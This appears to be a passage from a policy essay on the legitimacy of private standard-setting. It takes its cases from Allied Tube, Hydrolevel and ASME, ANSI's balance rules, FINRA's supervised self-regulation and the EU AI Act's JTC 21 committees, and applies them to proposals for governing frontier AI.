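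Allied's defence was that it had been lobbying. American antitrust law lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a law that will hurt a rival, and Allied argued that influencing the code was a way of influencing the governments that routinely adopted it. The trial judge accepted this and set the verdict aside, but an appeals court reversed that ruling, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the reversal by seven votes to two. The majority reasoned that no government had given the association official authority, and that some of the people making its decisions stood to profit from excluding a competitor. Allied had also gone beyond persuasion by taking over the vote. Following the association's rules did not protect Allied, because those rules lacked safeguards against bias from financial interests. Under the ruling, Allied could still lobby legislatures directly, or argue before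 the association that plastic fumes were dangerous.

The majority called the case close to the line and set no general rules on liability. Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought that people who help write safety codes for governments to adopt deserved at least as much protection as ordinary lobbyists.

The NFPA gave a vote to anyone whose fee and travel somebody would pay, and the steel companies had more reason to pay than almost anyone else. Its open membership was far wider than ICRP's or ACGIH's, which looks like good input legitimacy. But the people who would live and work in the buildings had an interest in both cheaper wiring and safe air, and few of them would have known about the meeting.

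A wider vote can be a useful check on an expert panel. ACGIH would have benefited from one when employees of Dow and DuPont were drafting limits for their own companies' products. Electrical experts also have no special claim to decide how much risk from fumes is acceptable in a tall building. But the 1980 meeting was a poor check because members could overturn the panel's decision without giving or hearing reasons.

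The vote also did not establish whether plastic conduit was safe. The association approved it for buildings of fewer than three storeys in the 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. A cautious body might have approved it in the same stages anyway. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) attributes the reversal to the threat of antitrust liability and reports that plastic conduit is now widely used.

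### Writing the question and the answer

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had more than 90,000 members and over 400 codes when its own case reached the Court. Its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code was law in 46 states and all but one Canadian province. One clause required every automatic heating boiler to have a low-water fuel cutoff, which stops the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, because a boiler that runs short of water can overheat or explode.

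McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades with a float-based design. In the mid-1960s a smaller company, Hydrolevel, introduced one with a fixed probe. Boiling water surges, so its level can briefly dip below a probe even when the boiler is safe. Hydrolevel added a short time delay to prevent needless shutdowns. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, an important customer, switched from McDonnell & Miller to Hydrolevel.

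John James, a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive at a boiler insurance company. *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*, a Texas A&M University teaching case, describes how James and a colleague took Hardin to dinner at a Chicago hotel, where Hardin agreed with their reading of the code. James then drafted a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay was acceptable, and Hardin suggested changes. The U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) that they worded the letter to draw a negative answer.

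ASME's staff routinely forwarded the letter to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, who had helped to write it. He could answer without consulting his colleagues if he called the reply "unofficial", so he wrote it himself. A full-time ASME employee signed the reply on the society's letterhead without checking it. Hardin wrote that a cutoff must work immediately, and that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. This does not follow, because a cutoff mounted high enough can have a delay of a few seconds and still stop the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the letter to tell customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

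Hydrolevel learned of the letter months later from a former customer and asked for a correction. In June 1972 ASME replied that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it confirmed the intent of the first letter and added a warning suggested by James, who by then chaired the subcommittee. Customers remained wary. In 1974, after a newspaper article about the affair, another ASME committee investigated, did not discover James's part in the original letter, and commended him for being forthright. His role became public only in March 1975, when he testified to a Senate subcommittee. Hydrolevel later sold everything it owned for scrap value, except the lawsuit.

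McDonnell & Miller and the insurer together settled for about $800,000. ASME continued to contest the case, arguing that it had gained nothing from the scheme and should not pay for the conduct of volunteers who had acted for their employers. It lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three, and settled for $4.75 million after a second trial on damages. The majority held ASME liable because Hardin had used the authority of its name, and because only ASME could take systematic steps to prevent a repetition. Justice Lewis Powell objected that the company that benefited had paid far less than the non-profit society whose name it misused. He feared that ASME might protect itself by refusing to answer questions about its codes.

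This abuse depended on expert discretion. The boiler code was about 18,000 pages long, and ASME received thousands of questions about it every year, so it could not put each one to a full committee. Many of the people qualified to answer worked for companies that the code affected. The employee who handled the letter was neutral, but he was in effect a clerk, and the later review relied on the same subcommittee. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James on because of his skill at influencing code-writing bodies, which the executive called a "planned strategy".

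ASME continued to answer questions but began to publish its interpretations, which soon led to some technical corrections. According to Texas A&M University, ASME now requires at least five people to review each interpretation, up from two.

### The rules that American standard-setters now follow

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body, accredits organisations that write standards and approves their work as American National Standards. The table summarises the main requirements that ANSI (2025) sets for them. ANSI (2026) confirmed in February that these rules remained in force unchanged.

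| Requirement | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| Openness | Admit everyone with a direct and material interest, without undue financial barriers, and not make a vote depend on membership of any organisation |
| Balance | Seek a mix of interests; for safety standards, the traditional test is that no category, such as producers or users, holds more than one-third of the seats |
| Lack of dominance | Prevent any category, person or organisation from using superior strength to shut out other views |
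| Consensus | Hold a recorded vote; in ANSI's example, a majority of members take part and at least two-thirds of those voting approve |
| Reasons | Try to resolve each objection, answer the objector in writing, and show unresolved objections to the voting members, who may then change their votes |
| Appeal | Provide an impartial appeal on questions of procedure |

The limit on seats prevents any single interest from blocking a two-thirds vote alone. On a committee of 30, ten steel makers who all opposed plastic conduit would lose if the other 20 members supported it, because 20 is exactly two-thirds. With one ally, the steel makers would block it. A two-thirds rule therefore makes it harder for one interest to push a standard through but easier to block one. At the 1980 meeting, with the same 390 votes for plastic and 164 genuine votes against, the steel companies needed about 226 recruits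 to prevent a majority, but would have needed only 32 to prevent a two-thirds vote. When the proposal is a stricter risk line, blocking it leaves people exposed to the danger.

The limit is also not strict. ANSI describes one-third as the historical criterion, and an organisation that fails to meet it must look for more participants but need not stop work. AARST (2026), which writes standards for measuring and reducing radon in buildings, likewise says that no category "should" exceed one-third. The limit's effect depends heavily on how an organisation defines its categories. ANSI forbids categories invented to evade the limit, but steel makers and the independent agents who sell their conduit could plausibly be placed in different ones. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) finds no generally accepted definition of balance, and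 wide differences in how standards bodies apply it.

ANSI requires a test for dominance only if an interested party complains in writing. Hydrolevel did not learn of James's part in the letter for four years, so it could not have complained about it during that time. The rules on balance and voting cover making and revising a standard, whereas the harm to Hydrolevel came from an interpretation of one.

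None of these rules funds participation. A ban on undue financial barriers can keep fees down, but someone still has to cover travel and salary for a member who reads drafts and attends meetings, possibly for years. A manufacturer can treat this as a business expense, but a tenants' group or a small union may have nobody to send. The committees writing European AI standards face the same difficulty. ANSI tells organisations to seek out users' views and to disclose who funds a member, but a committee can still satisfy the one-third limit while most of its members outside the producer category depend on industry for their living.

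The guaranteed appeal covers only procedure. A person who thinks a limit is too loose can insist on a proper hearing but cannot require anyone outside the committee to reconsider the limit.

Antitrust law fills some of these gaps, though mainly for businesses. Indian Head and Hydrolevel could sue because they had lost sales. When ACGIH kept its loose limit for vinyl chloride, no competitor lost a sale, and antitrust law is not designed to repair any harm workers suffered from breathing the chemical.

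### What the codes have done for safety

These scandals concern one vote and one letter, and the organisations involved have written many useful rules. Around 1900, boilers in the United States still exploded hundreds of times a year. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued state-wide boiler rules two years later, and ASME published its first boiler code in 1915, partly because manufacturers faced different requirements in different places. Deadly explosions became rare over the following century, even though boilers came to run at much higher pressures.

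This record measures harm rather than how widely the code was adopted. It also concerns a problem that technical bodies are well suited to handle, because a boiler explosion is hard to miss, investigators can often find the cause, and engineers can change the next edition of the code.

Other changes may also have contributed to the decline, so it doesn't show how much credit ASME deserves. States made the code compulsory and employed inspectors. Insurers, who had to pay for explosions, also inspected boilers. Steel, welding and automatic controls improved, and factories replaced many steam engines with electric motors. Comparing states, along the lines of Christensen and colleagues' study, would separate these causes better than the national trend does. The code probably helped a good deal, because it gave inspectors a definite standard to check boilers against.

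A good safety record also doesn't show whether the code excluded devices that were safer, or equally safe and cheaper. McDonnell & Miller's letter, for example, could ruin Hydrolevel without causing any explosions.

### What antitrust law would ask of AI companies

Hovenkamp applies this body of law to AI companies that might agree on safety rules. He doubts that courts would accept a bare agreement among competitors to hold back innovation, because companies seeking to maximise profit would almost certainly choose too little of it. He allows that a grave enough threat might change the courts' minds.

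He prefers a properly constructed standard-setting organisation, either private or public-private. Courts judge such bodies under the "rule of reason", which weighs a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. A challenger must show that the body has market power and that its standard actually limits competition on price or quality. An organisation that covers a whole industry usually has market power, so the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could well have it too if all the leading developers joined.

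The challenger would then have to show that the standard was unfair. Hovenkamp takes this test from *Eliason*, in which the court upheld a private foundation's refusal to approve a manufacturer's design for a commercial refrigerator. The manufacturer had to prove either that the foundation had discriminated against it in favour of its competitors, or that the conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Few challengers can prove either against a body of experts that follows a fair process. Hovenkamp thinks members could even agree not to release a product that the body had identified as unsafe.

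Such an agreement might be riskier than he suggests. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Allied Tube* that joint efforts to enforce a private standard face stricter scrutiny than an agreement on its content, and that any product standard is implicitly an agreement not to make or sell certain things. Judged only by its effect, a capability threshold that stops companies from releasing a model is therefore hard to distinguish from the agreement to hold back innovation that Hovenkamp expects courts to reject. A court would have to look at how the companies chose the threshold and whether evidence of danger supported it. It would also consider whether a new company could release its model by passing the same tests as everyone else.

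Hovenkamp favors private standards partly because he considers legislation too slow and too political, with too many interest groups represented. The complaint about speed is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. But many of those groups speak for people whom a threshold would affect, and a private body that leaves them out gains speed and loses input legitimacy. The antitrust rulings protect a developer whose model the body unfairly excludes, but they do not give a seat or vote to people whom a loose threshold would endanger.

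## The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority: self-regulation under a public supervisor

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, is the best-known American self-regulatory organisation, meaning an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members, often under a public supervisor. FINRA's supervisor is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that reviews its rules and can cancel its penalties. The association whose meeting the steel companies packed and the committee that answered McDonnell & Miller's letter were also private, but no public agency supervised them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named FINRA as the model for a body that would test the most capable AI models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI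 Models* (2026).

### Who holds which power

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 let stock exchanges largely govern themselves. William O. Douglas, who chaired the SEC later that decade, compared the government's role to a loaded shotgun behind the door, which he hoped nobody would need to use. The Maloney Act of 1938 extended self-regulation to brokers who traded outside the exchanges, and they formed the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD). An August 2026 essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts how experience exposed gaps in this system and Congress responded in 1975 by giving the SEC much more power over the private bodies' rules and penalties. NASD became FINRA in 2007, when it took over the regulatory work of the New York Stock Exchange.

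Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered securities association, and FINRA is the only one open to them. Unlike a timber company that quits a forestry scheme, a brokerage that leaves FINRA has to give up most of its business. FINRA can therefore bind unwilling firms only because Congress made membership mandatory.

| Feature | What FINRA does | What the law or the SEC adds |
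|---|---|---|
| Membership | Admits firms and registers their staff | Congress makes membership compulsory |
| Rules | Drafts them | The SEC publishes them for comment, approves or rejects the important ones, and can impose changes |
| Money | Charges its member firms fees | FINRA must file changes in its fees with the SEC |
| Board | Firms elect most of the industry governors, and the board appoints the public ones | The SEC must approve changes to the by-laws, and a 1996 SEC order requires public members |
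| Discipline | Examines firms, investigates them, and fines, suspends or expels offenders | The SEC can reduce or cancel a penalty on appeal, and a federal court can review the SEC's decision |

Some FINRA rules take effect without the SEC's prior approval. Of ten FINRA filings that the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page lists between 15 October and 23 November 2026, six took effect on filing, including four on the mechanics of overnight trading. The SEC approved two others and opened proceedings on whether to reject a change to arbitration between brokers and customers. FINRA can therefore change details quickly, but disputed changes take longer.

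Public governors outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. According to FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026), the board has 22 to 25 members. Ten come from the industry, including three from small firms, and one is the chief executive, which leaves 11 to 14 public seats. However, FINRA explains that the board appoints the public governors from candidates proposed by its nominating committee. The public governors can stop the industry from controlling the board, but investors have no more say in choosing them than nuclear workers have in choosing the members of ICRP.

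FINRA's income gives it conflicting incentives. Paying its staff out of fines would give it a reason to punish too much, so FINRA (2026) keeps fines separate from its operating budget and restricts their use. It also depends on its members' fees, which gives it a reason to punish too little. Compulsory membership reduces this problem because a firm that resents a new rule cannot take its fees elsewhere.

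FINRA is more accountable than any of the private bodies in the earlier cases. The SEC can change a FINRA rule, a power the Monitoring Board lacks over the IASB's accounting standards.

### What brokers' own records show

FINRA runs BrokerCheck, a public database of brokers' careers and disciplinary histories. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses it to follow about 1.2 million advisers, nearly everyone in the American industry between 2005 and 2015. FINRA sorts the entries into 23 categories, some of which, such as personal bankruptcy or a rejected complaint, need not involve wrongdoing. The paper counts six categories as misconduct, including criminal convictions, regulators' penalties and customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award.

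By this measure, 7.28% of advisers had a record of misconduct, and 0.6% had new misconduct recorded in any given year. The median settlement was $40,000, more than half the median American household's net worth in 2011.

About 27% of the currently registered advisers with a record had offended more than once. If misconduct were random across advisers, the figure would be about 2%. (Advisers stayed in the data for an average of 3.6 years after a first offence, and with a 0.6% chance of an offence each year, 1 − (1 − 0.006)^3.6 is about 0.021.) Even when Egan and colleagues compared people in the same firm, county and year, someone with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to offend in a given year. The chance of a new entry was 11% one year after an offence and still 1.5% after nine years. The same misconduct can produce several entries, which may explain part of the early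 figure but probably not the later one.

Firms did punish offenders, about half of whom lost their jobs within a year, compared with 19% of other advisers. But 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, so of every 100 offenders, roughly 50 stayed where they were and 22 moved to a new firm. The firms that hired them tended to employ more offenders already. More than one adviser in seven at Oppenheimer & Co. had a record of misconduct, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Misconduct was also more common at firms with retail customers, and in counties with many elderly or less educated people.

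This is a poor result for a regulator that can bar people from the industry. FINRA held and published information that predicted much of the harm. Publication alone protected the customers who could use that information, but those most at risk were probably the least likely to look it up or to know what the entries meant.

The study can't show how much misconduct there would have been without FINRA, or with the SEC doing the work directly. Egan and colleagues found the same patterns among investment advisers registered with the SEC, who owe their clients a stricter duty. That suggests public regulation did no better, though most of those advisers were registered with FINRA as well. A lax regulator's database would also show less misconduct, because the regulator would record less of what took place.

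About half of the misconduct entries came from disputes that customers had won or settled, and only about one in six came from action by a regulator. FINRA's record can be measured largely because people notice and complain when they lose their savings. If a capability threshold for biological weapons were set too loosely, there would be no such complaints before an attack.

### The Nasdaq failure and FINRA's answer to it

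NASD once owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded on it. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been 12.5 cents. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares paid at least $125 extra.

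In August 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to investigate and enforce some of its rules properly, and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) describes the order that followed, which bound NASD to 14 undertakings, including substantial public representation in its governance.

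FINRA now says the reasons for that safeguard have largely gone. On 2 November 2026 it asked the SEC to approve a smaller board on which industry governors would outnumber public ones by one or two. Not counting the chief executive's seat, public governors would hold between 5 of 12 and 9 of 19 seats. FINRA points out that NASD gave up Nasdaq in 2006, so the regulator no longer has a market of its own to favour. It adds that professional staff decide on enforcement, that independent bodies hear the cases, and that the audit committee would keep its public majority. It argues that more industry governors would bring expertise and represent a wider range of firms.

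The sale of Nasdaq removed a conflict of interest. But the SEC had also found that the regulated firms had too much influence over their regulator, and those firms still fund it. The argument that the board needs an industry majority for its expertise is weaker. With ten industry seats, the board already has plenty of people who know the business, and a majority would give the industry control of the vote without adding much knowledge.

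Comments on the proposal closed on 4 December. FINRA also needs relief from the 1996 order, so the SEC must agree to both requests before the change can go ahead. ACGIH, by contrast, needed nobody's permission to involve chemical companies' employees in its work. Public supervision makes such changes visible and gives opponents a way to object, though an SEC that sympathises with the industry can still allow them.

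### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

In 2022 FINRA penalised the brokerage Alpine Securities for breaking its rules and ordered it to stop. It later accused Alpine of ignoring the order and sought to expel it immediately through a fast-track procedure. Alpine sued, arguing that if FINRA was private, Congress had given it government power without enough supervision, and that if it was really part of the government, its officers had taken office unlawfully because the Constitution's Appointments Clause specifies who may appoint government officers. The first argument rests on the private nondelegation doctrine. National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) explains that this doctrine generally requires a government body to supervise any private body to which a statute gives a regulatory role.

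The trial court refused to stop the proceeding. According to Securities Lawyer 101's *Court of Appeals Partially Rules in Favor of Alpine Securities* (2024), the court reasoned that the Appointments Clause does not apply to FINRA because it is private, and that the delegation is lawful because the SEC can review all of FINRA's decisions.

On 22 November 2024 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia partly disagreed, by two votes to one. It held that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that FINRA may not expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its securities business, and a later SEC ruling in its favour cannot undo the damage. The court therefore barred FINRA from expelling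 Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time for seeking review had run out, but it let the fast-track proceeding continue.

The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, so the court decided only what Alpine was likely to prove. Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Sidesteps Questions Around FINRA's Constitutionality* (2024) stresses that the court left Alpine's main constitutional challenges undecided. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to take the case. FINRA still writes rules and fines its members, but ThinkAdvisor's *DC Circuit Ruling Deals Blow to FINRA's Disciplinary Authority* (2024) quoted a prediction that the decision would put "a giant target on FINRA's back".

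Some of the pressure since then has come from people who want FINRA abolished. Project 2025, the Heritage Foundation's conservative programme for government, proposed moving its work into the SEC. Lawyers who represent investors fear that FINRA has been making concessions to win over its opponents in the industry. PIABA's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* reports their testimony to Congress that FINRA had narrowed the pool of arbitrators without notice or public comment. These lawyers bring cases against brokers, so they have their own interest in who arbitrates. The complaint about notice is still serious, because it means customers had no chance to object.

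*Alpine* matters for AI because a private body that could block a model's release would hold a power much like expulsion. A developer could argue that losing months of sales in a fast-moving market is also irreparable harm, and that a public agency must review the decision before it takes effect. Alpine stays open while the SEC reviews its case, at some risk to its customers. Under the same arrangement, an AI model would stay in use while an agency decided whether it was too dangerous, and nobody can recall a model once the public has downloaded it. The Cato essay suggests that Congress should set deadlines for the agency in advance, along with a rule on whether a developer may release a model under interim safeguards during an appeal.

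### Whether the model is worth copying

Supporters of a FINRA for AI mostly point to what government lacks. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that existing government systems are not suited to detecting the risks of advanced models or judging developers' safeguards (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). An industry-funded body could pay salaries closer to those of AI companies and would not have to wait for Congress to fund it. An essay in Lawfare adds that AI risk is a collective action problem, because a developer that takes more care may lose ground to one that takes less. Rules that bind every developer would deal with that, and the essay notes that American finance has used supervised self-regulation for nearly a century.

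The argument that self-regulators can act faster than government has persuaded some unlikely people. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published a call to abolish FINRA and similar bodies as opaque and unaccountable. A year later, its article *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argued that such a body might be the best option for AI, because the technology changes much faster than federal agencies make rules.

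Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, is more sceptical in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), published by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. He accepts that self-regulatory organisations could help govern AI, but only in a narrow role secondary to democratic oversight. He worries about a system that entrenches a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

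FINRA's history supports much of this. An act of Congress in 1975 and an SEC order in 1996 corrected failures that the private bodies had not corrected themselves. The danger from established companies may also be greater in AI. Egan and colleagues counted 4,178 active firms in FINRA's database, so FINRA can survive a dispute with almost any one of them. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and each would supply a large share of a similar body's money and expertise.

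Frazier's point about government capacity also weakens the supporters' case. The SEC can supervise FINRA because it has its own examiners and market specialists. If no agency can judge an AI developer's safeguards, an agency will also struggle to judge whether a private body has tested them properly. Checking someone else's tests takes fewer people than running them, as supporters can reply, but the agency would still need people who understand the tests.

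The Cato essay proposes splitting up FINRA's functions. Several private bodies would develop tests and evaluate models, each under an agency with expertise in the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biological risks. Decisions to punish a developer or keep it out of the market would stay with the agency or wait for its review. The essay acknowledges that developers might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, so it proposes a common minimum standard. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would set that minimum and define the capability thresholds that bring a model under the rules. FINRA drafts its own rules and sends them to the SEC, whereas the private bodies in this plan would not set the thresholds.

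## European AI standards: industry committees asked to settle questions of rights and risk

The European Union's AI Act gives private bodies more say over acceptable risk than the Cato plan would. It requires AI systems in sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, policing and border control, to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leave only an "acceptable" risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. Two private organisations, the European Committee for Standardisation (CEN) and the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardisation (CENELEC), are writing standards that turn these terms into requirements engineers can follow. They work mainly through Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which they set up in June 2021.

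Some of those words conceal political choices. *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), a study for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, gives an example from James Davenport, who represents the British standards body. Software that shortlists job applicants could pick equal numbers of men and women, match the mix of people who applied, or follow some other pattern. Neither British nor EU law specifies which, but the program has to do one of them. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* says the organisations' task includes "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical matters.

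### How a standard gets its legal effect

The European Commission, the EU's executive, first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write the drafts, and the national standards bodies that make up the two organisations open them to public comment and vote on them. The Commission then checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard, known as a harmonised standard, gets a "presumption of conformity": regulators initially assume that its product meets the requirements the standard covers. Companies may show compliance in other ways, but this is the easiest. The EU's highest court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. In March 2024 it held that the public interest required the Commission to disclose the ones that two campaign groups had requested (Euronews, 2024).

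The current standards work covers high-risk uses of AI and does not draw catastrophic-risk lines for frontier models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPTs, and instead pointed their developers to a code of practice. But JTC 21 has faced the same kind of question, how much risk is acceptable, and has several years of experience to examine.

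### Who sits on the committee

JTC 21 does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, tried to reconstruct one for *Bias baked in* (January 2025). It searched LinkedIn and other websites and found 143 people who described themselves as members or whom other members described that way.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
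| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together supplied 55% of the members. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies and nearly a quarter for American ones, including four people from Microsoft and four from IBM.

The count is incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 and the researchers could not confirm everyone's membership. The industry share may also be somewhat too high, because a consultant looking for clients has more to gain from advertising a seat on LinkedIn than a civil servant does, though the researchers saw no reason to expect such a bias.

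The European Commission has given conflicting accounts of whether industry holds a majority on JTC 21. In January 2025 it acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. A year later, in a reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a questionnaire that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025. By that count, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half. However, the count includes only people who answered the questionnaire, and experts classed as independent may have industry clients.

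Influence depends on who does the work, which neither figure measures. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the subject in practice and at most five wrote the standards. Another expert described what looked like consensus among people from seven countries, who turned out to have the same line manager. Both spoke anonymously, but Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled experts from different countries defending comments from their own company. EU law calls for "appropriate representation" of affected groups but sets no numerical test like the American one-third guideline.

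Galvagna's study helps explain why so few people from outside industry take part. She interviewed members of JTC 21 and held a workshop for civil-society groups, most of which had no experience of standards. A standard takes two to five years to develop, and working on one takes a participant two to ten hours a month. People who miss meetings lose the standing they need to influence the result. CEN and CENELEC also require groups that want to take part directly as partner organisations to have members in at least four countries. Fewer than a quarter of the workshop groups with relevant expertise met this requirement. Her sample was small, partly because the committee's membership is secret, but the hours and the entry rules do not depend on the sample.

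EU law tries to compensate by funding four organisations, which represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They may comment and appeal, but they have no vote. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives an average of €366,000 a year for its work on standards in all fields, including AI. Its expert told Galvagna that the union's suggestions for one 60-page standard appeared in a single footnote. A technologist on the committee said that even industry experts were lucky to have one to three lines of their own text kept, so the single footnote may not mean that the union was singled out for exclusion.

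These organisations have since gained a larger role. The small-business group leads the working group on risk management, and consumer experts sit in every working group. ETUC leads the inclusiveness group, which reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), meant to bring in more participants. Leading a working group gives an organisation influence over a draft, but the national bodies decide whether to adopt it.

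In *The Standardization of Artificial Intelligence*, a talk that applies the input, output and throughput tests to these standards, De Cooman (2024) asks whether the legal promises of participation are just "pious wishes". That is a little harsh for groups that now lead parts of the work, but it fits people who have no organisation taking part on their behalf, such as asylum seekers whose cases an AI system may help to decide.

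### Drafts, votes and the Commission's influence

Outsiders can read a full draft during the public comment period but cannot see how it was written. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and under their code of conduct, participants should not reveal who else attended or whom those people work for. Even the Commission doesn't know the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person. Consultants do not have to disclose their clients publicly.

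The Commission defends this secrecy by arguing that a draft has no legal effect until it appears in the Official Journal. It adds that releasing preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, whose national members sell the finished standards. The first argument does not account for how much the experts decide before publication. Roach and Rappaport could check ACGIH's chemical limits because the cited studies were in libraries, but an outsider who wants to know why JTC 21 chose one test over another has no comparable record. The committee's chair has at least published a dashboard of its projects, which he called highly unusual for a standards committee.

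Public comments go to the national standards bodies, which decide whether to forward them to JTC 21. Those bodies also hold the votes, and industry is well represented in those that publish their membership. Corporate Europe Observatory found that civil society made up 4% of the French AI committee and two of the 89 members in Britain, while industry held 30 of the 52 places in the Netherlands. A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, although the head of a delegation must present the position its national committee has agreed.

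De Cooman thinks the arrangement is constitutionally doubtful. Because private organisations write the standards, the EU's courts can interpret a standard but cannot annul it directly. He also thinks public authorities do not adequately control standards before they take effect.

The Commission has since shown some control. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers without votes, and CEN and CENELEC must report to it every six months. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. Unlike the SEC, which can change a FINRA rule, the Commission cannot rewrite a standard's technical content. But it can refuse to cite a standard, or write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short. After the Commission cites a standard, the European Parliament and national governments can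 still object.

This oversight mattered in a dispute over quality management. Some JTC 21 members, especially those from large American technology companies, wanted to adopt ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also the editor of JTC 21's own project on the subject. The international standard dealt mainly with risk to the organisation using AI, while the AI Act deals with risk to people. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the international definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit. The Commission ruled the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary.

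### Two missed deadlines and a gap that companies filled

The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission had requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date and then a second deadline in August 2025. In May 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028, partly because the standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others were still in preparation.

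Some people in the process suspected large technology companies of stalling to keep the work in international bodies, where they are stronger. The delay over quality management has a more innocent explanation, since the existing standard did not fit the law. Whatever the cause, the Act's high-risk rules will not yet protect a job applicant whom biased software rejects in early 2027. In Schmidt's terms, the delay began as a failure of efficacy, which is a throughput problem, and became a failure of output as well.

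Companies meanwhile have to decide for themselves what the Act requires. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone describes the effect in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (Just Security, June 2026). Suppose a government agency uses AI to look for benefit fraud, and no standard specifies how many innocent people the system may flag. The agency or its supplier will write down what it considers acceptable. If the system later harms someone, courts and regulators will consult that document because they have little else, and its definition may become what the law means in practice.

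Cofone's main example of the harm is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. He argues, plausibly, that a published limit on errors could have forced an earlier correction, but this is hard to prove because an agency willing to ignore thousands of complaints might also have ignored a standard. He acknowledges that a court may reject a company's definition, so companies bear some risk too. His essay still weakens a common argument against JTC 21, because when the committee fails to produce a standard, the decision doesn't automatically return to parliament. In practice it often falls to a single company, with no trade union or consumer group involved.

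Publishing the remaining standards would not guarantee protection either. De Cooman contrasts telecommunications standards, which let equipment and services work across borders, with the scandal over breast implants that a French company filled with industrial silicone. EU law required medical-grade silicone, but a German certifier had approved the implants. The checking failed more than the rule did, as in the cases where accounting standards brought no gain without enforcement. Under the AI Act, most companies will assess their own high-risk systems. In 2024 De Cooman thought it was too soon to judge the standards' output, but he doubted they would be the most effective way to protect fundamental rights.

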